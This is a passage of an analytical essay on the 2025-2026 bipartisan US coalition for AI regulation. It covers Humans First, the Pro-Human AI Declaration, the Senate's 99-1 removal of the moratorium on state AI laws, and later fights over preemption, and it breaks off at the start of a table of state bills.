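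The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on the risks of advanced technology since 2014, hosted the meeting. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* recounts that the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, opened by telling attendees that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated. Most polls give a lower figure, but this was probably a good opening for people who had just learned who else was attending.

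Groups on the left and right need more than agreement in polls to organise together. They need a demand narrow enough for each side to support for its own reasons, because a socialist and an economic nationalist who tried to write a complete AI bill together would disagree over taxes or visas. They also need go-betweens, because union organisers rarely know Tea Party activists, and someone to pay for staff and hotels. Each side needs messengers its own people trust, since a conservative who would ignore Sanders might listen to her pastor.

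In a 1985 model by the political scientist Randall Calvert, a decision-maker can learn most from an adviser with a known bias when the adviser recommends something contrary to that bias. Congress expects Democrats to criticise Trump's AI policy, so a Trump loyalist who criticises it is more useful to a campaign than another Democrat.

### The groups and their money

The Future of Life Institute can afford to be the host. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million in 2021. In early 2026 the institute launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to its press release, Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026).

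Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies in Washington for AI safeguards. He and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First Action, which supports politicians who back safeguards. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) covers the group's fundraising, which includes $20 million from Anthropic. Carson works alongside people who object to AI companies' political influence, while one of those companies helps fund his election work.

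Brendan Steinhauser, the former Tea Party organiser who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, is the most frequent go-between. He has signed letters with Bannon, and in July 2026 he and Carson both signed one about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for an investigation that could lead to rules on testing, incident reporting and the release of dangerous models. The AI Policy Network, another bipartisan group, focuses on preparing the government for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

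Unlike these groups, unions have members who pay dues. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, all joined the campaign. Unions can also bargain directly with companies. Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' union, told Axios that an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training was an example of what people can do while Congress does nothing.

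Parents' groups have little money, but legislators find it hard to refuse a meeting with a bereaved mother. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, campaigns for federal protection of children from both social media and AI. She told Axios that parents like her would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. This suggests that offering a child safety bill may not draw these parents away from the alliance.

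### Humans First, together and apart

Humans First began as an attempt to put the left and the right in one organisation. Joe Allen, the "War Room" contributor who considers AI blasphemous, discussed the idea with leaders of the Center for AI Safety in the summer of 2025. In January 2026 two people from the Center incorporated the group in California, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. It launched in March with a conservative wing under Amy Kremer and a progressive wing under Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign.

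Steinhauser had recommended Kremer when the centre's staff asked him who could lead conservatives. She organised some of the first Tea Party protests in 2009, ran groups supporting Trump, and helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she did not take part in the attack. This history would rule her out as a spokeswoman for most causes with progressive backers, but it also makes it very hard to call her disloyal to Trump.

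The group asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies. Kremer also led supporters to the office of Daniel Perez, the speaker of the Florida House, to demand that he pass an AI bill that had cleared the state senate. Spitfire News reported that the bill would stop children from opening companion chatbot accounts without a parent's consent.

Humans First did not last as a joint organisation. In April, a month after Trump supporters and climate campaigners met in a New York church hall, it announced that it was now a group of "grassroots conservatives" and that Kremer would lead it. "The left and the right operate in completely different ways," she told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). The progressives were to form a separate organisation. McCoy left, as did Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties.

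Kremer described the split as practical, because activists follow people they trust and her supporters would not trust Democrats. In Transformer's view, attacks from the right also played a significant role. The split gave the conservatives a staff without any Harris campaigners, but it may not have changed the daily work much, because the two wings already had separate leaders.

### The letter to Trump

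Kremer's group organised its May 2026 letter entirely on the right. Bannon and 60 others signed, including about three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

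The signers asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. The demand was narrow enough that people could support it for different reasons, such as fear of bioweapons, distrust of Silicon Valley, or concern that some companies had talked of selling their best systems to countries with different values.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the White House separately that month and also wanted review before deployment. It thought the federal centre that tests AI models should at least give technical advice until Congress could create a dedicated agency. The risks it suggested reviewing included "manipulation and influence operations", and a conservative worried about censorship might well have refused to sign a letter that listed that risk. By writing separately, the two groups could press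 for much the same thing without agreeing on whether to include it.

The results were poor. In the week the letter became public, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI, Fortune (2026) reported. He signed a weaker one on 2 June, and Kremer claimed it as a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. She had asked for compulsory testing and government approval, but the order led to a voluntary framework. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking the president to publish the framework.

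The letter may have helped to save some version of the order, but it is hard to tell because the White House was already considering more oversight before Kremer wrote. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration as saying that nobody in Kremer's group had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all". The administration would have reason to say this even if it were false, but nothing in the order contradicts it.

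### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The New Orleans guests produced a text that both sides could sign. According to Hardin, participants drafted the Declaration in several workshops, and the coalition ratified it in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute wrote the preamble, according to its own working page, *Keep The Future Human* (2026). The institute, as host, therefore supplied the document's account of the problem, a "race to replace" people with machines.

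The document's 33 principles, grouped under five headings, include concerns from both sides. Conservatives got a principle that AI should not supplant family, friendship and faith communities, while progressives got principles against monopolies and for sharing the gains from AI broadly. Some items are specific, such as a ban on legal personhood for AI systems and a requirement to test chatbots, "like drugs", for whether they increase suicidal thoughts.

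The drafters reached agreement partly by omitting some issues. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* does not mention China, immigration, data centres or whether federal law should override state law. It also does not specify whether the gains from AI should reach people through taxes, wages or public ownership. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, attached a note that some of the provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration" before they could become policy.

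The signers near the top of the list are an unusual mix that includes Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Further down are a travel agent, a sports photography website and a German network that looks for extraterrestrial intelligence. Several organisations appear twice, and at least 19 of the individuals work for the Future of Life Institute. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of support, and the document's value comes mostly from the first few dozen names.

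The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that AI safety groups' populist allies do not necessarily share the groups' most extreme fears. They can still work together as long as they want the same safeguards.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

The institute brought the alliance to Washington on 15 September 2026 for an event it called the Pro-Human Assembly. Besides Sanders and Bannon, the planned speakers included Blackburn, Casar, Weingarten, Garcia, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Sanders told the audience that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie" and challenged AI chief executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who wanted guardrails.

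Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other, so they did not have to agree on a text. Curi reported that Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing". Bannon blames technology companies for Trump's unwillingness to regulate, according to Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026). This lets Bannon attack the policy without breaking with the president, and both men can keep their supporters' loyalty.

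The speakers generally wanted stronger safeguards but did not agree on which ones, and Sanders and Bannon openly differed over China. Sanders had arranged a practical follow-up for the next day, a private, bipartisan briefing for senators with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. A private briefing is politically much safer than a rally for senators who want to hear about the risks without appearing in public beside Bannon or Sanders.

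### Do mixed coalitions win more often?

Political scientists have studied alliances like this one, though not on AI. Robin Phinney argued in *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) that groups gain influence by working with partners unlike themselves. A legislator expects a union to want protection for workers, so she learns little from the union's support. If churches and business groups also support the policy, she learns that it has wide backing and will probably cause her less trouble than she feared. Phinney studied groups lobbying on American social policy, including the welfare reform of 1996. These cases suit her argument because advocates for poor people have little money to offer and must find influence elsewhere.

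In *When Diversity Works* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk examined whether coalitions with more varied members got what they wanted more often, using data on 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Variety helped on issues that attracted a lot of attention, but not on obscure ones, where coalitions of similar groups may even have done better. A mixed coalition is harder to hold together and tends to ask for something vaguer, and these drawbacks outweigh the benefits when an issue gets little attention.

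Her result fits well with Culpepper's argument about salience, and suggests that Sanders and Bannon's alliance should weaken considerably once a dispute becomes technical and the public stops paying attention.

Committee chairs in Congress ignore the great majority of the bills that members introduce. In *Prioritized Interests* (2020), Geoffrey Lorenz studied which bills they take up. He collected interest groups' positions on thousands of bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, and measured how many different industries and causes each bill's supporters represented. Committees were more likely to take up bills with more varied support. Neither the number of supporting groups nor the size of their campaign contributions showed the same relationship. Lorenz argues that chairs don't like to waste time on a bill that will fail later, and that varied support is a sign that it might survive.

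These studies measure different outcomes, so one cannot average their effects into a single figure for how much a mixed coalition helps. All three are also observational, and groups may back a bill because it is already advancing, so some of the apparent effect of variety may come from the bill's good prospects. Lorenz measured variety by industry and cause rather than ideology. A left-wing and a right-wing nonprofit that both work on AI safety might add little variety by his measure, while teachers, actors and evangelical churches add a good deal.

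Mixed coalitions probably win more often, but the evidence is strongest that they can get a committee's attention and influence decisions the public is watching. None of it shows that they can win the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. The five countries Junk studied have no equivalent of the filibuster, and Lorenz's main result concerns bills that have not yet reached the floor.

### The charge of hidden sponsorship

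Critics on the right say Humans First is "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign funded by someone else. If they are right, the variety of its supporters would not inform legislators. Jordan Schachtel made the accusation in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He blamed effective altruists, members of a movement that urges donors to use evidence to do the most good, many of whom worry about catastrophes from AI. Sacks, who had already complained of effective altruists' "propaganda money", according to Fortune (2025), shared the article on X.

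Parts of the charge are true. People from the Center for AI Safety set up Humans First, and the centre lent it money. Kremer told Transformer that the group had not repaid the loan and would not say how large it was. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave the centre more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Coefficient's main backer is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser of the Humans First meeting in New York, signed the Declaration under the Center for AI Safety's name.

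Transformer has the fullest account of this history, and it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder. But the conservative Washington Examiner reports the same central facts, so they do not depend on a friendly outlet.

Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that she did not know who he was, and that he had given nothing to the centre for several years. His gifts ran until at least early 2024, which is more recent than "several years" suggests, and money from an old grant can still fund a new loan. But nobody has produced evidence that Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving paid Humans First directly. It is also unclear who else funds the group, which did not answer Transformer's question about other donors.

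Some of the other evidence against Humans First is poor. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien emphasised the group's use of Action Network, an organising platform for progressive causes, and its staff who had worked for left-wing campaigns, but a group with a progressive wing would naturally have both. Berrien also treated the label "nonpartisan" as a retreat from the "America First" slogan, but the group called itself nonpartisan in March, before it adopted the slogan in April.

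The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, put spending by effective altruist donors at $5.9 billion over six years. According to coverage of the group's report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, only about $611 million of this went to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations, so the total is a poor measure of spending on AI campaigning. Pixel Envy also says the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with an institute that Trump's former chief of staff oversees.

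Calling Humans First a front would also require evidence that its sponsors control it or that its members are insincere. Its behaviour since April suggests otherwise. Kremer abandoned the cross-party design that the founders had wanted and turned to protests against data centres. In October the group published a platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, 2026). Bay Area philanthropists would be unlikely to fund a campaign for visa restrictions. Allen had been attacking transhumanism for years before anyone from the Center for AI Safety called him.

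Grassroots opposition is also real, though it is only loosely connected to Kremer. In July, Transformer found more than 30 people protesting against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Few of them knew more about Humans First than its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the protest, learned only that day that Kremer had been involved in the January 6 rally. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she said.

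Several of the accusers also have undisclosed backers. Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's approach to AI and keeps its donors secret, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Public First Action does not have to name its donors either. Groups that accuse AI companies of buying influence have more reason than most to disclose their own funding, and their critics' secrecy does not excuse theirs. Humans First could answer much of the charge by publishing the size of its loan and the names of its donors.

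## How the alliance blocked a federal ban on state AI laws

The alliance won its biggest victory before it had an organisation. In the summer of 2025, about six months before the meeting at the New Orleans Marriott, opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws got it removed from a bill that Trump badly wanted. Many of these opponents had no connection to Bannon or Sanders, and some had no complaint about technology companies.

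### A ban inside a budget bill

House Republicans put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems, as quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Because the ban was on enforcement, it would have suspended laws that states had already passed. It would also have stopped more than 1,000 bills then before state legislatures, according to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*.

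The industry had a reasonable complaint. A company usually sells the same model in every state, and Altman told Cruz at a hearing that it was hard to imagine complying "with 50 different sets of regulation". But Congress was not offering a national standard to replace the state laws. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told The Texas Tribune (2025) that blocking state laws while the federal government did nothing amounted to deciding "to prioritize innovation over everything else".

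The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for it and afterwards said she hadn't known it contained the moratorium. Woolf recounts that she wrote that she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the moratorium and would have voted no. If every other vote had stayed the same, a no vote from her would have defeated the bill. Republican leaders would probably have found another vote, since two of their members had missed the vote and a third had voted "present", but they might also have dropped the moratorium to win her back.

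A plain ban on state laws has no obvious effect on the budget, so it was unlikely to survive the Byrd rule in the Senate. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote it so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get certain federal broadband grants. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* describes how he first applied this condition to a $42 billion broadband fund and then limited it to $500 million of new money for AI infrastructure.

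Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said the new version had a loophole that still put the whole $42 billion at risk. A later draft, printed in the Congressional Record, gives her some support. Under it, a state that accepted any of the new money and then enforced its AI laws could lose "grant funds", and the clause did not limit the loss to the state's share of the $500 million. Cruz's procedural fix had therefore created a political problem, because rural states wanted their broadband money.

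### The Republican objections

On 27 June, 17 Republican governors (2025) asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary, led the effort. The governors praised the rest of the bill and endorsed "American AI dominance", but they objected that Congress was "burying a provision", without proper debate, that would take away states' power to protect people. They listed the laws they stood to lose, including Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's requirement that companies tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

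The signatures probably mattered more than the arguments. Thirty-two of the Senate's 53 Republicans, including Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota, represented the 17 governors' states. Senators can safely ignore a Washington advocacy group, but it is awkward for them to vote to cancel a law their own governor signed.

Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz’s AI Moratorium Gains Momentum* counted 260 state legislators and 40 attorneys general from both parties among the moratorium's opponents. Pluribus News reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology".

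Texas state senator Angela Paxton wrote to Cruz and the state's other US senator, John Cornyn, on 30 June. She argued that Congress would be "trampling on states rights", and that Texas's work on child pornography, privacy and "holding Big Tech accountable" would be "rendered moot". She also warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks on Texas infrastructure, to which local governments would have to respond first, according to GovTech's *Senate Drops AI Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill*. Texas had just enacted a broad AI law, and its legislature was not due to meet in regular session again until 2027.

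The Dallas Express noted that Paxton's husband, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, was trying to take Cornyn's seat, so she had a reason to embarrass Cornyn. The same article quoted Teamsters president Sean O'Brien calling the moratorium "a disaster for communities and working people". She and O'Brien both presented it as an attack on local control.

The Texas Tribune named four Republicans as the provision's most ardent opponents in the Senate: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Blackburn sent Thune a letter against the provision. Hawley also signed the letter, and he promised on Bannon's podcast to get the provision removed.

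### Why four Republicans were enough

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and the other 47 senators sat with the Democrats. Under reconciliation, Republicans could pass the bill alone if no more than three of them defected. Three defections would produce a 50 to 50 tie, which Vance could break as vice president, but a fourth would defeat the bill by 51 to 49.

Removing the moratorium without changing the rest of the bill also required four Republican votes. An amendment to strike a provision needs a majority, and a tie defeats it. If all 47 Democrats supported it, the amendment would fail 50–50 with three Republicans and pass 51–49 with four.

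Several Democratic amendments failed that night because they attracted too few Republicans. Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire lost by 49 to 51 when she tried to save some clean-energy tax credits, with support from Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. Democrats could find at most one or two Republican supporters on most subjects, but four Republicans had already objected publicly to the proposed ban on state AI laws.

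The amendment made it easy for these Republicans to rebel, because they could vote against the moratorium and still vote for Trump's tax cuts, as Blackburn, Hawley and Johnson all did. Probably none of the three would have brought down the whole bill over AI, but Republican leaders had few votes to spare. The Washington Times (2025) reported that with Paul and Thom Tillis of North Carolina already opposed, they could lose only one more Republican. They lost Collins, and the bill passed by 51 votes to 50.

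Of the four Republicans in the 51–49 majority, only Hawley is clearly a populist, so populists alone did not decide the vote. Paul is a libertarian, and Johnson is better known for wanting to cut spending. All 51 votes were necessary, including those of Sanders and Warren, but the four Republicans were decisive because their votes were in doubt. Bannon and his listeners could put pressure on them, which a left-wing campaign mostly could not do.

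### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

Cruz needed to win back only one of the four to have a chance, and over the last weekend of June he reached an agreement with Blackburn. The pause would last five years instead of ten and would apply only to states that took some of the $500 million. States could keep enforcing laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The last exemption was meant to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry had championed to stop AI tools from copying singers' voices.

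The exemptions covered only "generally applicable" laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The draft did not define such a burden. An AI company could therefore have argued that almost any costly child-safety rule imposed one, and a state that misjudged whether its law was exempt could have lost its grant.

Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, Woolf reports. Unions, church groups and parents who had lost children also kept up their opposition, and the Writers Guild of America East urged its members to call their senators. On the Monday evening, Blackburn abandoned the deal. She said in a statement that the provision could let large technology firms "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment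 to remove it.

A furious Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily if the other side had not backed out. He blamed China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union and "transgender groups", among others. Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general.

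Cruz was talking about the hours before Blackburn withdrew, and he may have been right about the votes then. If she had stayed with him and only Hawley, Paul and Johnson had joined the Democrats, an amendment to strike would have tied and failed. But Collins co-sponsored that amendment, according to Inside Privacy, and if she also disliked the compromise, the opponents had their fourth Republican without Blackburn. Beall told Woolf that by about one in the morning everyone realised "the votes weren't there", which could still be true if Cruz was right about the earlier hours.

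### What the 99–1 vote measured

Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. He said that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway. Shortly after four in the morning on 1 July, Cruz and 98 other senators voted to remove the moratorium, and one voted to keep it.

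The vote total overstates opposition to the moratorium, since even its sponsor voted against it, having conceded before the roll call began. After he conceded, a vote to keep the provision could not save it, and an election opponent could use that vote in an advertisement about children and chatbots. A senator who had been ready to support the moratorium the day before therefore had strong reason to vote against it.

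Tillis, who cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, had announced on the Sunday before the vote that he would not run again. He said this gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. His case is only weak evidence that retiring senators felt freer to support the moratorium, because Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who was also retiring, voted with the majority to remove it.

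Real opposition was therefore between about 51 and 99 senators, and probably much closer to 51. The vote does show that almost no senator wanted to defend the moratorium in public once it was losing. It was still a serious defeat for the industry. The provision had been the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and Sacks and Kratsios had supported it from the White House. The lopsided margin also gave opponents a figure to cite against later proposals for a ban.

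### The second attempt, in the defence bill

The next attempt came in November 2025, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were considering adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so members often attach unrelated measures to it, knowing that opponents will hesitate to vote against the armed forces. Trump backed the idea the next day, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" or China would catch up, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

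Unlike the budget bill, the defence bill is not subject to the Byrd rule, so supporters of preemption could propose a straightforward ban without involving broadband money. But the defence bill can be filibustered, so they would have needed seven Democrats to reach 60 votes even if every Republican senator had agreed, and they could not count on every Republican.

Hawley, Greene and Huckabee Sanders objected again. Angela Paxton organised a second letter to Cruz and Cornyn, signed by 16 Texas state senators, nine Republicans and seven Democrats, according to Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump’s order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the measure "a poison pill". On 26 November, members of Congress wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose both the defence-bill plan and a draft executive order that had become public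 a week earlier, according to the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025).

In early December the leaders gave up on putting the measure in the defence bill, and the final bill did not include it. Scalise said they would look for another place to put it. Because neither chamber voted on the idea, it is unclear which objectors mattered most. Republican leaders may have feared losing their own members, Democrats may have refused to accept the measure in the negotiations, or both.

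### What the executive order could and could not do

Trump signed his order, Executive Order 14365, on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 and refer them to the task force. States with such laws would become ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. The order directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state AI law.

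The broadband condition is legally vulnerable because it closely resembles the one the Senate had just struck out, 99 to 1. Congress decides how to spend federal money, and an agency generally cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorise. A state that lost its grant could cite the July vote as evidence that Congress had considered and rejected this condition, though courts are wary of reading much into bills that did not pass.

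Some newspapers reported that Trump had "blocked" states from regulating AI. In Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025), Mike Masnick called this a basic error, and he was right, since a president cannot preempt state law by himself. Baker Botts explained that for the order to affect a state law, the Commerce Department would have to identify the law, the Justice Department would have to sue, and a court would have to grant an injunction. A company that ignored the state law in the meantime would risk enforcement.

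A statute like the moratorium would have suspended nearly every state AI law on the day it took effect. Under the order, the government has to challenge the laws one at a time and find a legal argument that fits each.

### Lawsuits and agency action since the order

The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026. Its first known target was Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, the only state law Trump's order mentioned. Musk's xAI sued the state on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

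The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it required and authorised discrimination by race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Sacks said companies should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. Even if a court accepted the equal protection argument, it would be of little use against a state law unrelated to discrimination, such as a requirement to report safety incidents.

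Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the company sought an injunction, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, as saying that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration thus got much of what it wanted without a court ruling. It probably does not deserve all the credit, because Colorado politicians had been trying to amend or delay the law before xAI sued.

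A case in Minnesota went less well for the administration. The state had banned "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban violated its freedom of speech, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). It was odd for the administration to oppose the ban, because a year earlier Cruz had steered a law through Congress, signed by Trump, that made sharing such images without consent a federal crime.

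On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the Minnesota ban. His main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law before suing, which suggested that the harm was not urgent. The case record in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that he also found that the public interest favoured the state, but did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day. The ruling is somewhat encouraging for other states, but a company that sues promptly might do better.

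The FTC tried a different argument on 1 July, when it asked for public comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's original act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The order's reasoning was that if a state makes a company change a truthful answer, the company has to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Judges would decide the question in any case, and since 2024 they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress wrote a law.

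In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, Levy (2026) reported that states were increasingly legislating on AI six months after the order, though they had moved from sweeping bills to more targeted ones. Fear of a federal lawsuit may have contributed to that shift, but governors had already vetoed or derailed several of the broader bills because they thought them too hard on the industry.

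### Why blocking needs less agreement

The political scientist George Tsebelis explained in *Veto Players* (2002) why some governments struggle to change policy. A veto player is a person or group whose consent is needed for a change. A proposal can replace the status quo only if every veto player prefers it. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer such proposals exist. If there are none, the status quo survives even if everybody dislikes it.

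To illustrate the politics with invented numbers, suppose we score AI policy from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict rules), and today's mix of state laws scores 4. A populist Republican senator's ideal is 5, a progressive Democrat's is 9 and the president's is 1. Each prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal.

A moratorium would move policy from 4 to 0. Both senators prefer 4, so they vote against it without having to settle the difference between the Republican's position of 5 and the Democrat's 9. If the Democrat then proposes a federal law that scores 8, the Republican votes no, because she is 1 point from the status quo and 3 points from the proposal. The two senators could agree on 5.5, but the president is closer to 4 and would veto it. Policy therefore stays at 4, since the president blocks any stricter rule and the senators block any weaker one.

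The 99 senators formed a blocking coalition, whose members have to agree only on stopping a measure. The operative text of Blackburn's amendment was just "Strike section 40012." She used Congress's inability to agree as an argument for the amendment, telling the Senate that "this body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology" and that the states had acted instead.

The moratorium was already in the reconciliation bill in July, so opponents needed a Senate majority to remove it. Because reconciliation bills cannot be filibustered, the Democrats depended on Republican rebels. The defence bill would have been easier to block in this respect, since 41 senators could have filibustered it.

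The example also leaves out changes to the status quo. States keep passing laws when Congress fails to act. If those laws raised the score to 6, the president and the Republican would accept a federal law at 5 that overrode those laws, but the Democrat would now refuse because 6 is closer to what she wants. Defeating the moratorium therefore gave Democrats less reason to accept a weak national standard later. Real bills also cover several subjects, so negotiators can sometimes trade one for another, as Cruz tried to do with Blackburn.

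### Rival explanations for the result

States' rights is probably the best single explanation, because it applies to both attempts. Governors, attorneys general and state legislators had an interest in keeping their own powers, and the Republicans among them could lobby Republican senators as allies. But few of them opposed preemption on principle. Blackburn said that states should keep their laws "until" Congress passed preemptive laws of its own on children's safety and privacy. The Republican governors complained about waiting for "as-yet-unwritten regulations". Both objected to losing state laws before federal ones replaced them, which is a narrower position than believing that AI policy belongs to the states.

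Child safety was the most common public argument against preemption, and supporters of preemption evidently found it hard to answer. Cruz exempted child-safety laws in his compromise, and Trump, in his December order, told his advisers not to recommend preempting them. Cruz's exemption did not save the moratorium, which suggests that opponents had other objections too. This is not conclusive, because they had good reason to think that the "undue burden" condition made the exemption unreliable.

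Copyright and the rights of performers mattered mostly through one senator. In Blackburn, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, she listed copyright infringement and the copying of people's voices among the harms of AI, and she comes from the state of the ELVIS Act. An industry with few friends elsewhere in the Republican Party happened to have a close one in the senator whom Cruz most needed. That helps to explain why she objected, and why Cruz could tempt her with an exemption for likeness laws. It does not explain Paul, Johnson or the governors of Idaho and Wyoming. (Blackburn also announced in August that she was running for governor of Tennessee, so she may have been thinking about the powers of that office.)

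Senate procedure shaped the first defeat in two ways. Because of the Byrd rule, Cruz resorted to threatening broadband money, which Axios (2025) reported as one of the Republicans' main grievances. Senators can also offer almost unlimited amendments to a reconciliation bill, so Thune could not easily prevent a vote on the moratorium. But procedure cannot be the only explanation, because preemption also failed in the defence bill, which had different rules and no broadband condition.

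Objections to company authority played a smaller part than Bannon's role might suggest. Bannon told The Wall Street Journal on the night of the vote that "you just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade", and Blackburn and Paxton both attacked large technology firms. But the 17 governors called AI a "critical sector" in their letter and did not complain about the companies' political power. Anger at the companies may well have moved Blackburn in the last few hours, when a single vote could have mattered, but most opponents of the moratorium had no need to share that anger to oppose it.

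## State laws and local fights over data centres

Because the moratorium failed, states could keep regulating AI. The left and the right also seem more likely to win in state legislatures than in Congress, because most legislatures can pass a bill by simple majority and their members live near the parents and farmers who say AI companies have harmed them. Even so, two popular Republican AI bills failed in 2026 in states that Republicans control.

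### Five state bills

| Bill | Sponsors | Votes | White House | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
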